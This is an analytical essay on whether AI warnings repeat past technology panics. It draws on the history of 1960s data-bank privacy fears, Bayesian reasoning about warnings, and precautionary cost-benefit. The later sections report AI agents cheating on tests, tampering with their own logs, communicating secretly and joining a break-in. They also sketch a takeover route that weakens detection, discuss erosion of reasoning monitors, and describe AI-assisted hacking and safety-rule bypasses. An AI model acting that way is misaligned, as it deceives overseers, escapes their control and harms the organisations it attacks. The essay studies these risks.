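Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden went further than the American planners had proposed. Each keeps a central population register and gives residents a personal number, which tax offices, hospitals, schools and banks all use. The number is close to the universal identifier that the HEW committee opposed. These countries are still among the freest in the world.

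Sweden and Norway have had abuses. In 1973 journalists revealed that a secret Swedish intelligence agency had been keeping files on left-wing activists, and in 1996 an official commission found that Norway's security police had illegally watched the left for decades. In 2013 a newspaper revealed that police in southern Sweden had a file on more than 4,000 Roma, including children. As with the American Army's files, police and intelligence officers committed these abuses with their own records, and the population registers were not the main cause.

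The Nordic experience refutes the claim that a central register is enough to end freedom. It is much weaker evidence about how safe a register would be elsewhere, because these countries are small, have high trust in government and long traditions of open records, and adopted data protection laws between 1973 and 1987.

A good record cannot rule out a rare disaster either. The four countries have run computerized registers for a combined 230 years or so without a dictatorship. When an event has not happened in a number of trials, statisticians put its highest plausible rate at about three divided by that number, which here is 1.3 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of a dictatorship within 50 years would be almost even. The real risk is surely much lower, but showing that requires other evidence.

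The Netherlands shows why the rare case matters. When Germany invaded in 1940, the country had an excellent population register, kept on paper. The occupiers used it to find Jews, and about three quarters of the Jews in the country died, compared with about 40 percent in Belgium and a quarter in France. Historians point to several causes for the higher death rate, including the type of occupation and the difficulty of escape, so nobody can say how many deaths the register caused. Resistance fighters thought the register important enough to set fire to the Amsterdam registry in 1943.

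### What the alarm cost

Nordic researchers can answer questions that are very hard to study in the United States. In 2002 Kreesten Madsen and colleagues used Danish personal numbers to link vaccination records with autism diagnoses for all 537,303 children born in Denmark from 1991 to 1998. Vaccinated children were no more likely to develop autism. The registers also save money. Denmark took a census entirely from its registers in 1981. Kraus reports that in 1992 GAO saw no reason to think the United States could do the same by 2000. The 2020 US census cost about $14 billion.

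Not all of this can be blamed on the alarm of 1966, because the National Data Center would not have contained vaccination records or a register of every resident. Most of its planned archive was tax and Social Security tapes, so economic research is a fairer example of what the country may have lost. In 2014 Raj Chetty and colleagues used tax records on more than 40 million children and their parents to show how much a child's chance of rising out of poverty depends on where the child grows up. The economists of 1965 had wanted data for this kind of question. If the center had opened, Americans might have had some of the answers decades earlier, and tapes that agencies erased in the meantime would have survived.

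Some statisticians at the time doubted the gain would be large. The head of the National Center for Health Statistics called supporters of data banks "wildly optimistic" about the available data. In January 1967 the Census Bureau said matching most government records was impossible and matching the rest would be very expensive. So the loss was probably small at first and grew as computers improved.

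The bureau also kept linking records without a data center. It had used tax returns for business statistics since 1954. In 1982 it used existing records on small businesses instead of mailing four million questionnaires, which saved nearly $70 million. The alarm could have done more damage than it did. From 1967 to 1970 members of Congress introduced 114 bills to restrict the census, including one from Jackson Betts that would have cut the compulsory questions to seven. None became law, and even Gallagher opposed making the census voluntary.

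Fear of a national data bank has blocked or slowed other projects. In 1974 it helped defeat FEDNET, a network that would have given agencies cheaper shared computing. In 2008 Congress banned a federal database of individual students' records, and the ban makes it harder to compare what graduates of different colleges earn.

Sweden had such disputes despite its early law. In 1986 the press revealed that sociologists had spent two decades collecting records on about 15,000 people who had grown up in Stockholm, most of whom did not know. The researchers had to destroy the key that connected the data to names. Years later other researchers matched nearly all of the anonymous records to new data by comparing details such as birth dates and family circumstances. This rescued a valuable study, but it also showed that removing the names had given little protection.

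American statisticians have since found safer ways to link files. The Census Bureau replaces names and Social Security numbers with codes that stay the same for each person in every file, so a researcher can join the files without learning who anyone is. The researcher works in a secure facility, and staff check the results before releasing them. For the 2020 census, the bureau also added small random errors to published figures, using a method called differential privacy, which limits what anyone can learn from them about one person. Someone still has to keep the original records, as Paul Baran pointed out in 1966, so these methods depend partly on rules and honest staff.

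In 2017 a federal commission recommended a National Secure Data Service that would link files temporarily for approved research and not store them permanently. Congress authorized a trial version in 2022, 57 years after Ruggles's committee had asked for a center. The new design is closer to Dunn's idea of leaving most files where they were.

### Verdicts on the laws

| Law | Effect on the harm people feared | Strength of the evidence |
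|---|---|---|
| Hesse, 1970 | Redirected | Moderate; the state built its computers under supervision |
| Sweden, 1973 | Redirected | Moderate; registers grew under license |
| Privacy Act, limits on sharing, 1974 | Delayed | Moderate; agencies' own habits may explain part of the delay |
| Privacy Act, limits on the Social Security number | No visible effect | Strong; Congress opened a wide exception in 1976 |
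| New Zealand, 1976 | No visible effect | Weak; nobody knows what the police would have done without it |
| France, 1978 | Prevented a general link between files; delayed narrower ones | Strong for the public reaction, weaker for the law |
| Computer Matching Act, 1988 | Delayed some matches | Weak; it rests mostly on what officials said |

In the United States, the best evidence of an averted harm is the decline in political surveillance, which had little to do with these laws. The FBI had more than 21,000 domestic security investigations open in 1973 and about 600 by late 1976. Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines in 1976 that required a stronger reason to investigate, but most of the drop came before they took effect, while Congress and the press were exposing what the FBI had done. The surveillance was real and it shrank after people objected, so the warning that it would keep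 growing counts as *averted*, at least for those years.

The Nordic countries and New Zealand built central files and stayed free, contrary to the prediction that such files would end free society. There is therefore little reason to think that Americans escaped tyranny because they rejected a data center.

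## The argument that AI warnings repeat past panics

The claim that central files would end free society is one of many failed predictions of technological disaster. People who doubt today's warnings about AI point to such failures. They argue that people have always feared new technologies and have nearly always been wrong, and that the fears about AI are therefore probably wrong too.

### The argument and its best examples

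Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, published the best-known version of this argument, *Why AI Will Save the World*, in June 2023 (Andreessen, 2023). He wrote that "every new technology that matters" had set off a moral panic, including electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet. By a moral panic he meant a contagious belief that a technology will destroy society or the world. He admitted that many technologies have had bad results, and that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about. He objected that panic inflates concerns that may be legitimate, which makes serious problems harder to deal with. He also thought panic helped established companies get rules that would shut out competitors.

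Andreessen relied for his history on Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old newspaper clippings about inventions people feared. The site displays praise from the psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who wondered whether statements about AI and human extinction would one day appear there.

James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, went further in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. He called the fear of AI only the newest of many panics and wrote that every earlier one had been mistaken. One of his examples is a 1964 New Republic article that announced an age of famine. In the early 1970s, other writers thought the earth could not sustain four billion people, but it now has about eight billion. Lewis added that people have feared mass unemployment from machines since the early nineteenth century, and that automation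 has created more jobs than it destroyed.

The best example is Paul Ehrlich, because he was a Stanford biologist and gave dates for his predictions. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and that it was too late to prevent a large rise in the world's death rate. Famines killed a few million people in that decade, but the death rate fell. When the book came out, farmers were already planting new, high-yielding kinds of wheat and rice. India's wheat harvest in 1968 was about a third bigger than any before it.

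By the standard used for the privacy critics, Ehrlich was wrong. He could not claim that his warning had averted the disaster, because he had said it was too late. False alarms like his can also do harm. Fear of overpopulation helped the Indian government justify a campaign in 1976 and 1977 in which doctors sterilized about eight million people, many of them under pressure.

Nanotechnology is a closer parallel to AI because, as with AI, some of the people giving the warnings understood the technology and hoped it would succeed. In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler described molecule-sized machines that could copy themselves and might consume everything in their path if they escaped. Around 2005 some technologists expected such machines within ten years and wanted a single international body to control them, but nobody came close to building one.

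Several writers updated the argument in 2026. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, recalled newspapers of the 1940s that called the first electronic computers a "controlled monster" that might soon be in control. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, was more concerned with rushed regulation. Lind saw AI as a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce and defense rather than one thing to regulate, and so thought that existing laws, with some changes, could deal with its dangers.

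*Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) collects failed predictions by eminent people. After the First World War, a British prime minister said that the next war would wipe out European civilization. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" toward nuclear war. Mueller also notes that today's warnings are harder to refute. If someone says that AI has a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade, and humanity survives, that person can claim to have been 90 percent right.

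The strongest version of the argument relies on only two claims. The first is that people, including experts, raise alarms about new technologies whether or not they are dangerous, and the second is that most of those technologies turn out well. If both are true, widespread alarm about AI is weak evidence that AI is dangerous, even if some past fears were reasonable.

### Why the fears keep coming back

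The psychologist Amy Orben gives a careful account of why people raise alarms so often in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). She starts with radio. Americans owned 1.5 million sets in 1923 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the pediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas, and she compared these children to alcoholics. Researchers later asked nearly the same questions about comic books, television, video games and social media.

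Orben describes a cycle with four stages:

1. A new technology spreads, and people link it to some change in society that already worries them, such as teenage violence.
2. Politicians gain attention by promising to act, but leave it to scientists to find a solution.
3. The scientists have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they start again from the beginning.
4. Before they have useful answers, a newer technology appears and everyone starts to worry about that instead.

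Familiarity may help to end each panic. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, a 2023 study, found that people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young.

This supports the first claim in the panic argument. If parents and researchers have reacted to radio, comics and smartphones in much the same way, the reaction must depend partly on the people reacting.

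But Orben's fourth stage weakens the second claim. In her account, a panic usually ends because people find something new to worry about, not because scientists have shown that the old technology was safe. So a fear's fading is poor evidence that it was false. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, a paper from June 2026, overlooks this when it suggests that some concerns about AI may fade as earlier privacy fears did. It cites portable cameras, which alarmed people in the late nineteenth century. People got used to cameras, but they also changed the law. In 1903 New York banned companies from using someone's picture in advertising without consent.

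Most of Orben's cases also concern children and entertainment, where the critics were parents, doctors and politicians, so they show little about warnings from people who build a technology. Orben doubts that governments should restrict technologies merely as a precaution, because that could block useful ones, but she also writes that it is "just a matter of time" before someone invents a harmful one. She cites David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's bad effects are clear, it has become expensive and slow to control. In 1974, Westin gave Congress the same reason for acting on data banks.

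### Were the alarms really false?

Researchers have tested the premise most thoroughly in health and the environment. The European Environment Agency's two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001 and 2013) consist mostly of cases in which governments had a warning and did too little. For the first volume, the editors asked industry representatives for cases in which precautions had proved unnecessary, but received none that they considered suitable.

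For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched books, articles and websites for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation," interviewed experts, and compiled 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. Most of the cases came from a few critics of regulation. Hansen and Tickner then compared each case with reviews by international scientific bodies or, where there were none, by national agencies or in journals.

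A case counted as a false positive only if a government had taken regulatory action against the supposed risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence," meaning 67 percent or more, that the risk did not exist.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism |
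| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites, which can help form carcinogens but prevent botulism |
| False positive | 4 | The sweetener saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner concluded that false positives are rare and that fear of them is no reason to avoid justified precautions. Their count does not fully support this, because it covers mistaken regulations rather than mistaken warnings. The vaccine scare was false and led many parents to refuse the vaccine, but it is not among the four cases they counted because no government restricted the vaccine.

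The researchers' judgments are also open to dispute. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) had published the same count earlier in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007) objected in *Regulatory False Positives* that they had called many uncertain risks "real" without demonstrated harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. One questionable entry on the list of real risks is monosodium glutamate, a flavoring that American regulators consider safe.

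The share of false alarms depends heavily on these choices. If only the 28 real risks and the 4 false positives count as settled, one case in eight was a false alarm. If the 11 unregulated alarms were also false, the share is about a third. If all 32 unsettled cases also turn out harmless, it is nearly two thirds. The one-third figure is uncertain because the unregulated alarms include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women.

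Still, the list counts against the claim that alarms are always wrong, even though critics of regulation had chosen most of the cases as examples of false alarms. It includes the ozone layer, air pollution, and lung cancer from secondhand smoke. Even if Cox were right about half of the 28 cases, the claim would still be false.

### Which cases to count

The 88 cases cannot show how often warnings in general are right. The researchers started with alleged false alarms, so they left out warnings that everyone now accepts. The agency's other chapters have the opposite bias because they mostly cover warnings that governments should have heeded.

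Popular collections are even more selective. In notes on a copy of Andreessen's essay, the scholar Alan Jacobs asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted a bad outcome from a technology and, if so, where those people were in the Pessimists Archive. One candidate is Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who warned in 1925 that leaded gasoline would slowly poison the public. American drivers could buy it until 1996. Because a warning like Henderson's is not funny, people are less likely to share it than a clipping about the dangers of the bicycle.

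People who agree on the facts can still disagree about which warnings failed. Mueller and Lewis both argue that fears about AI are exaggerated, but they disagree about the most important case, nuclear war. Mueller lists predictions of it among the failures, while Lewis, in the CSIS essay, treats it as the one technological danger that really did threaten humanity. Mueller also agrees with a newspaper editorial that society can restrain a dangerous invention once it decides to, which suggests that some predicted harms didn't happen because people acted on the warnings.

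Some of the warnings cited as failures were partly right. Lewis mocks a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people, when Covid-19 killed 7 million. But that figure includes only the deaths that governments reported. The World Health Organization estimated that nearly 15 million more people than normal died in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the pundit was not far off. The British prime minister was wrong about the end of European civilization, but the next war did kill tens of millions of Europeans. Cars, one of Andreessen's examples, kill more than a million people a year. Most people still want cars because the benefits are worth the harm, but that doesn't mean the people who feared accidents were panicking.

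People who worry about AI have asked for a dataset of past predictions that a technology would cause a catastrophe. It would record whether people who worked on the technology shared the fear, and whether the claim could have withstood criticism at the time. Nobody seems to have built one, and the list of 88 cases is the closest substitute.

In a dataset of this kind, the supposed panics would probably fall into very different groups. Victorian doctors feared that railway travel could drive passengers mad, but nobody had a serious theory of how trains would end the world. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop a particle accelerator in Europe because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the earth. Physicists had studied the possibility and agreed that the accelerator was safe, whereas experts on AI have no such agreement about AI.

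No dataset of past warnings can help much in judging warnings of human extinction. Anyone alive to look back at old extinction warnings will find that none came true, whether the danger was tiny or large. This does not make the warnings more believable, but it means that their failure is much weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

One can also compare forecasters rather than technologies. *Yes, you should panic about AI* (Bregman, 2026) argues that the small group of experts who warned about AI has made accurate predictions for ten years, while those who dismissed it as hype have repeatedly been wrong. This comparison is sensible because it uses evidence about the people giving the warnings, but it is selective if one picks the successful forecasters afterwards. Forecasters can also be right about how fast AI will improve and wrong about what it will do. Ehrlich's forecast of population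 growth, for example, was fairly close, but the mass famines he expected in the 1970s did not happen on the scale he predicted.

Skeptics have used the record of the privacy warnings in this argument. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, published *The Privacy Panic Cycle* in 2015, and its *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020) lists that report beside Orben's work. But many privacy fears of the 1960s came true, including those about company dossiers, wrong records and linked files.

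One correct warning refutes the claim that warnings are always wrong, but it is almost no evidence of how often they are right. Adding the privacy warnings to a list of 20 false alarms gives one success in 21, or about 5 percent, while adding them to a list of asbestos, leaded gasoline and the ozone layer gives a much higher rate. Counting each privacy prediction separately would not make the estimate reliable, because the predictions came from the same few people in the same dispute, and that dispute attracts attention partly because its critics now look prescient.

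### What a warning is worth as evidence

Suppose a good dataset existed. The next step would be to work out how much a warning should change anyone's mind. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of serious harm before one hears the warning. They should come from the base rate, the share of similar technologies that caused serious harm. The likelihood ratio is the share of harmful technologies that had such warnings, divided by the share of harmless ones that did.

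Suppose 5 percent of new technologies cause serious harm, so the prior odds are 1 to 19. Warnings come before 80 percent of the harmful technologies and 40 percent of the harmless ones. The ratio is 2, so a warning raises the odds to 2 to 19, or a probability of about 9.5 percent. The table shows this case and three others, all with invented figures and the same prior.

| Harmful technologies with a warning | Harmless technologies with a warning | Likelihood ratio | Probability of harm after the warning |
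|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 2 | 9.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 5% |
| 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 30% | 3% | 10 | 34% |

The second row represents Andreessen's claim that every important technology sets off a panic. If he is right, a warning carries no information, so the probability stays at 5 percent. Many people who use the panic argument mistakenly reason as if a history of false alarms made a technology safer than it would have been if nobody had complained.

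A warning would be evidence against harm only if harmless technologies attracted more warnings than harmful ones, as in the third row. That might happen if people fear what is strange and overlook slow dangers in familiar products. To show that it does happen, skeptics would need to compare their clippings about harmless inventions with the results of a similar search for warnings about harmful ones.

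The fourth row covers a rarer kind of warning, such as when many of the people building a technology describe a specific way it could cause a disaster. If such warnings seldom come before harmless technologies, they deserve much more weight than a newspaper editorial. Nanotechnology shows that they can still be wrong. Nobody knows the real ratio for these warnings, but it matters more for AI than the history of radio does.

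Mueller is right that a single "10 percent" warning is almost impossible to refute, but the same arithmetic can test a long list of them. If 30 unconnected warnings each had a 10 percent chance of coming true, all 30 would fail only about 4 percent of the time. A long list of failures can therefore show that such warnings have less than a 10 percent chance of coming true. It cannot rule out smaller risks, because if each warning had a 1 percent chance, all 30 would fail about 74 percent of the time. This test works only for disasters that would leave survivors to record them.

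### When precaution pays

An unlikely danger may still be worth guarding against. In the simplest case, a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss it would prevent. If a disaster has a 5 percent chance of causing $100 billion in damage, and a safety measure would prevent half the damage, the measure is worth up to $2.5 billion.

The scholar Talbot Page applied similar reasoning to environmental risks in 1978. As the US National Academies explain, he thought a decision required considering how likely and how harmful each kind of error would be, both missing a real danger and acting on a false one. When the possible harm is many times greater than the benefit, "at least a reasonable doubt" about safety may be enough to justify action.

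The swine flu scare of 1976, one of the four false positives, shows how the rule works in practice. That January, soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new kind of swine flu that resembled the flu of 1918. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December, officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and they stopped the program. According to Hansen and Tickner, vaccinated people were several times more likely to get the syndrome than unvaccinated people.

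The vaccination program cost governments about $124 million, and lawsuits cost about $100 million more. The flu epidemic of 1957 had cost the country $7 billion and about 70,000 lives. If vaccination could have prevented half the financial loss from a similar epidemic, the program was worth its cost as long as the chance of an epidemic was above about 6 percent. The program was a reasonable bet given what scientists believed at the time, so a false alarm does not always mean a bad decision.

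But officials would have done better to make the vaccine and store it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. One member of the vaccine committee suggested this, and the committee hardly discussed it, partly because distributing the vaccine later might have taken too long. Storing the vaccine would have cost nearly as much at first, but it would have avoided most of the injuries and lawsuits. The danger was uncertain, and in a British experiment, four of the six volunteers given the virus had only minor symptoms. When a danger is uncertain, a precaution is worth more if people can reverse or delay it.

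The rule also assumes that one has counted all the downsides, including those of caution. The National Academies point out that a policy of caution protects people only if it does not take much money from other needs or create serious new risks. Delaying AI could, for example, make medicines arrive later and give less careful developers an advantage.

The main objection to the rule is that it could justify almost any government restriction, because someone can always imagine a large enough loss. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction amounts to an average loss of 8,000 lives, without counting future generations. Andreessen raised this objection about people who had proposed air strikes on data centers, writing that their kind of precaution might require large amounts of violence and death to prevent something that nobody could test.

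The objection is sound when the probability is a guess. Nobody can tell a chance of one in a million from one in a billion for an event that has never happened, and the choice changes the answer a thousandfold. Precautions can also lead to imagined disasters, since a ban on AI might have some tiny chance of preventing the discovery that would have saved humanity. Air strikes on another country's data centers would risk nuclear war, and the calculation should count that risk against them. A person using the rule should therefore have evidence for the probability and a reason to think that the precaution would reduce it.

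The objection is much weaker against the 10 percent estimate that Mueller criticizes. A 10 percent chance of killing everyone would justify expensive precautions, and the argument for them would not depend on tiny probabilities or on counting future generations. Anyone who rejects those precautions has to show that the estimate is too high or that the precautions would not work, and the history of other technologies cannot settle either question.

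## What the privacy record implies for particular AI warnings

It makes more sense to examine particular warnings about AI, and the privacy critics can help with this. A fairly small group of people made their claims within a few years of each other, yet some of the claims held up far better than others. The differences suggest five questions to ask about a new warning:

1. Does it name a mechanism? The HEW committee said in 1973 that a shared identification number would make files much easier to link, and SAVE later showed that it does. People who predicted the end of free society seldom explained how a country would get from a large file to a dictatorship.
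2. Who gains from the harmful use? Commercial dossiers kept growing because advertisers paid for them. A harm can also last when nobody gains from it, if nobody gains much from preventing it either. Old arrests stayed in FBI files without an outcome for that reason.
3. Does it depend on one actor or one design? Political opposition stopped the National Data Center, but agencies and companies linked files without it.
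4. Does it give a date? Gallagher gave none, so nobody in 1990 could have said whether he was wrong or merely early.
5. Is the rebuttal only that the harm is not happening yet? Westin and Baker's visits to computer users in the early 1970s showed little about what organizations would do once storage was cheap. The Nordic registers are a better rebuttal of the claim about freedom, because those countries had the supposed cause for decades without the harm.

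These questions come from one history, and nobody has tested them on warnings whose outcomes were still unknown. A false prediction can also pass most of them easily. Paul Ehrlich's prediction of mass famine included a mechanism and dates, and it did not depend on any one government's behavior. Only the last question would have exposed its weakness, because Ehrlich's critics could point to better crops already in the fields.

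### Misuse for cyberattacks

Security agencies and AI companies warn that AI will help criminals and governments break into computers. The moderate version is that attacks will become faster, cheaper and more common. The severe version is that attackers will overwhelm the defenders and shut down hospitals, banks or power grids. If the moderate version is right, we should expect AI systems to score higher on tests of hacking skill and do more of the work in real attacks, and we should expect victims to lose money.

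AI systems have improved at hacking faster than informed people expected. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared a survey's predictions with the results. The median forecast was close for math and fairly close for programming, but 20 percentage points too low for a test of hacking skills.

AI has also taken on more of the work. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed the Chinese government sponsored had used its model Claude for most of the steps in attacks on about 30 organizations, and had got into a few of them. The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) collects published reports of such attacks:

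| Year | Reported attacks involving AI | Attacks in which AI reportedly did some of the attacking itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | No figure |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 |

The rise may be partly because companies and journalists now look for AI, and according to the website, its counts reflect what people noticed and wrote up. Only about half of the 289 cases have its highest grade of evidence. A change in reporting less easily explains why the share of cases in which AI did some of the attacking rose from 16 percent in 2025 to 45 percent in 2026.

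Governments have seen the same trend. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). India's cybersecurity agency warned that attackers using AI had triggered unauthorized payments at financial and technology firms (The Hacker News, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026). The subtitle of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says the activity of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, has crossed "a significant threshold."

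Larger claims need more care. In CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026), "linked to" could include attacks in which a criminal used a chatbot to translate the ransom note. The percentage also doesn't show how many of the attacks would have happened without AI.

Thieves clearly gain money from this kind of misuse, and governments gain secrets. The harm also does not depend on any one actor. *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that after GitHub removed one AI hacking tool, researchers found 7,596 new internet addresses running it, about 90 percent of all those they identified. Not every address running the tool was necessarily used in an attack, and some users may have been testing their own systems. Still, removing the tool from GitHub did not stop people from running it, much as stopping one data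 center did not stop agencies from sharing files.

AI companies can make their own products harder to misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 advanced systems for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The time its testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers could still get around every system's rules. These improvements also do little to prevent misuse of models that anyone can download and modify, and the British cyber agency named cheap open models as one reason attacks were costing less.

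The best rebuttal is the British agency's own statement that attackers were not exploiting any new kinds of weakness and that the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked. If so, ordinary precautions still work, but many organizations do not take them. Equifax left a known flaw unpatched for two months in 2017, and such a delay is more dangerous when attackers can search for flaws constantly and with little effort.

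Defenders can also use AI to find and fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them. The warning would look wrong if AI use kept rising for several years while break-ins and losses stayed level or fell. It would look exaggerated if investigators found that criminals were using AI for attacks they would have made anyway. The evidence from 2026 supports the moderate version of the warning, but the severe version has not come true, and a count of small attacks cannot show whether it will.

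### Loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. The worry is slightly older than the dispute over the data center. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that people who gave a machine a purpose had better be sure it was the one they wanted, because they might not be able to intervene in time. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

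The usual argument begins with training, in which developers reward a system for succeeding at tasks. The system may learn to succeed in ways they did not intend, such as cheating. Hiding the cheating, gaining extra access or avoiding being shut down may also help a more capable system succeed. In the worst case, people cannot undo what it has done. The early signs would be systems that cheat while recognizing that users don't want this, gain access nobody gave them, conceal evidence and become harder to monitor.

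In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found that models cheated on its tests even though their own reasoning identified this as something users did not want. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) attributed the cheating to misalignment, meaning that a system's aims differ from those of its users.

A much larger incident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated through an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

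Most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool a scoring program. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to the exercises, but they believed the program would reject answers they had obtained in the wrong way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeated OpenAI's early, mistaken explanation that the agents wanted to steal the answers. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. At least 20 percent of the agents in the investigators' data showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the records contained false entries, all on a small scale.

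Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, called this "exactly what has been predicted." A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, said more cautiously that they had expected deception in pursuit of arbitrary goals but had made no detailed prediction of how the agents would reason or recruit one another. Many of the matches between Arthur Miller's 1967 article and later events are also only general.

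The incident supports the warning only to the extent that it would have been less likely if the warning were wrong. The exercises made cheating likely. Redwood Research, whose chief scientist was one of the three investigators, reported that the exercises' designers estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs could not be attacked in the way the instructions required. An OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reported that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

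One commenter suggested a simpler explanation than "rogue agency": the agents were trying very hard to complete a task, and communicating or hiding information helped them do it. This may well be correct, but it does not count against the warning. The argument about loss of control requires systems that pursue a goal by means people would forbid, whether or not they are malicious, and these agents did so on a large scale.

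People had not fully lost control, since OpenAI later deactivated the main model involved. But OpenAI's staff may not have ended the attack. Activity fell sharply on July 12, when many of the agents' runs ended at once, and the investigators did not know why they had.

The investigation had serious limits, most of which the report describes. The three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days and could not question the main model. OpenAI decided which dates and questions they could cover and could remove confidential information, though they said they had noted any important removals. They also had to rely on another OpenAI model, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the records. LessWrong readers objected that the report was not truly independent. The main facts are probably sound, because they come from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of agents'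 work, but the explanation of why the agents acted as they did is less certain.

### How far current systems are from escaping control

One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full takeover by AI. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she describes a possible route to takeover. Agents would first set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and weaken the systems meant to detect it. They would then draw in newer models as the company handed more of its work to AI. By the time they controlled the company, governments and armies might depend on its systems.

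This warning is more specific than most of those the privacy critics gave. It names steps, and Cotra expected agents to be capable of the first one within about six months, or by early 2027. There is much less evidence for the later steps. "Halfway" is also a personal judgment, since nobody can measure the distance to an event that has never happened. The forecast is about what agents could do, so it would not be refuted if no such operation appeared in spring 2027. Testing it would require an experiment in which agents try to set one up.

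Other researchers have judged the immediate danger low. In October 2025 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4 posed very little risk of contributing to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work, and METR agreed after reviewing the evidence. Such judgments can go out of date within months, and they are compatible with Cotra's warning because they apply to particular models and she is worried about later ones.

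The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with Cotra more fundamentally. In a 2025 essay, they argued that AI is a "normal technology," like electricity or the internet, whose effects will spread over decades because organizations take time to change. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that "normal" does not mean "mundane or predictable." They argue that people will decide how much authority to give AI systems, and can limit it with audits, monitoring and restricted access.

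This is a better rebuttal than "not yet," because it gives a reason for the delay that might last. Laws and agencies' habits similarly slowed the linking of files for decades after computers could do it. But slow adoption by hospitals or banks would not protect anyone from a failure inside an AI company, which can use its own newest systems at once. The agents in July also gained access that nobody had decided to give them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore depends heavily on whether monitoring works.

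### Whether people can still monitor AI systems

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read the reasoning and block an action that looks harmful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, July 2025) warned that this opportunity "may be fragile" and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. For *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), AISI interviewed experts about how people's ability to oversee AI was likely to change.

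AISI then checked its own warning. In December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated." *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), gives some of the figures. Without writing down any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. Reading a model's written reasoning reveals less if the model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

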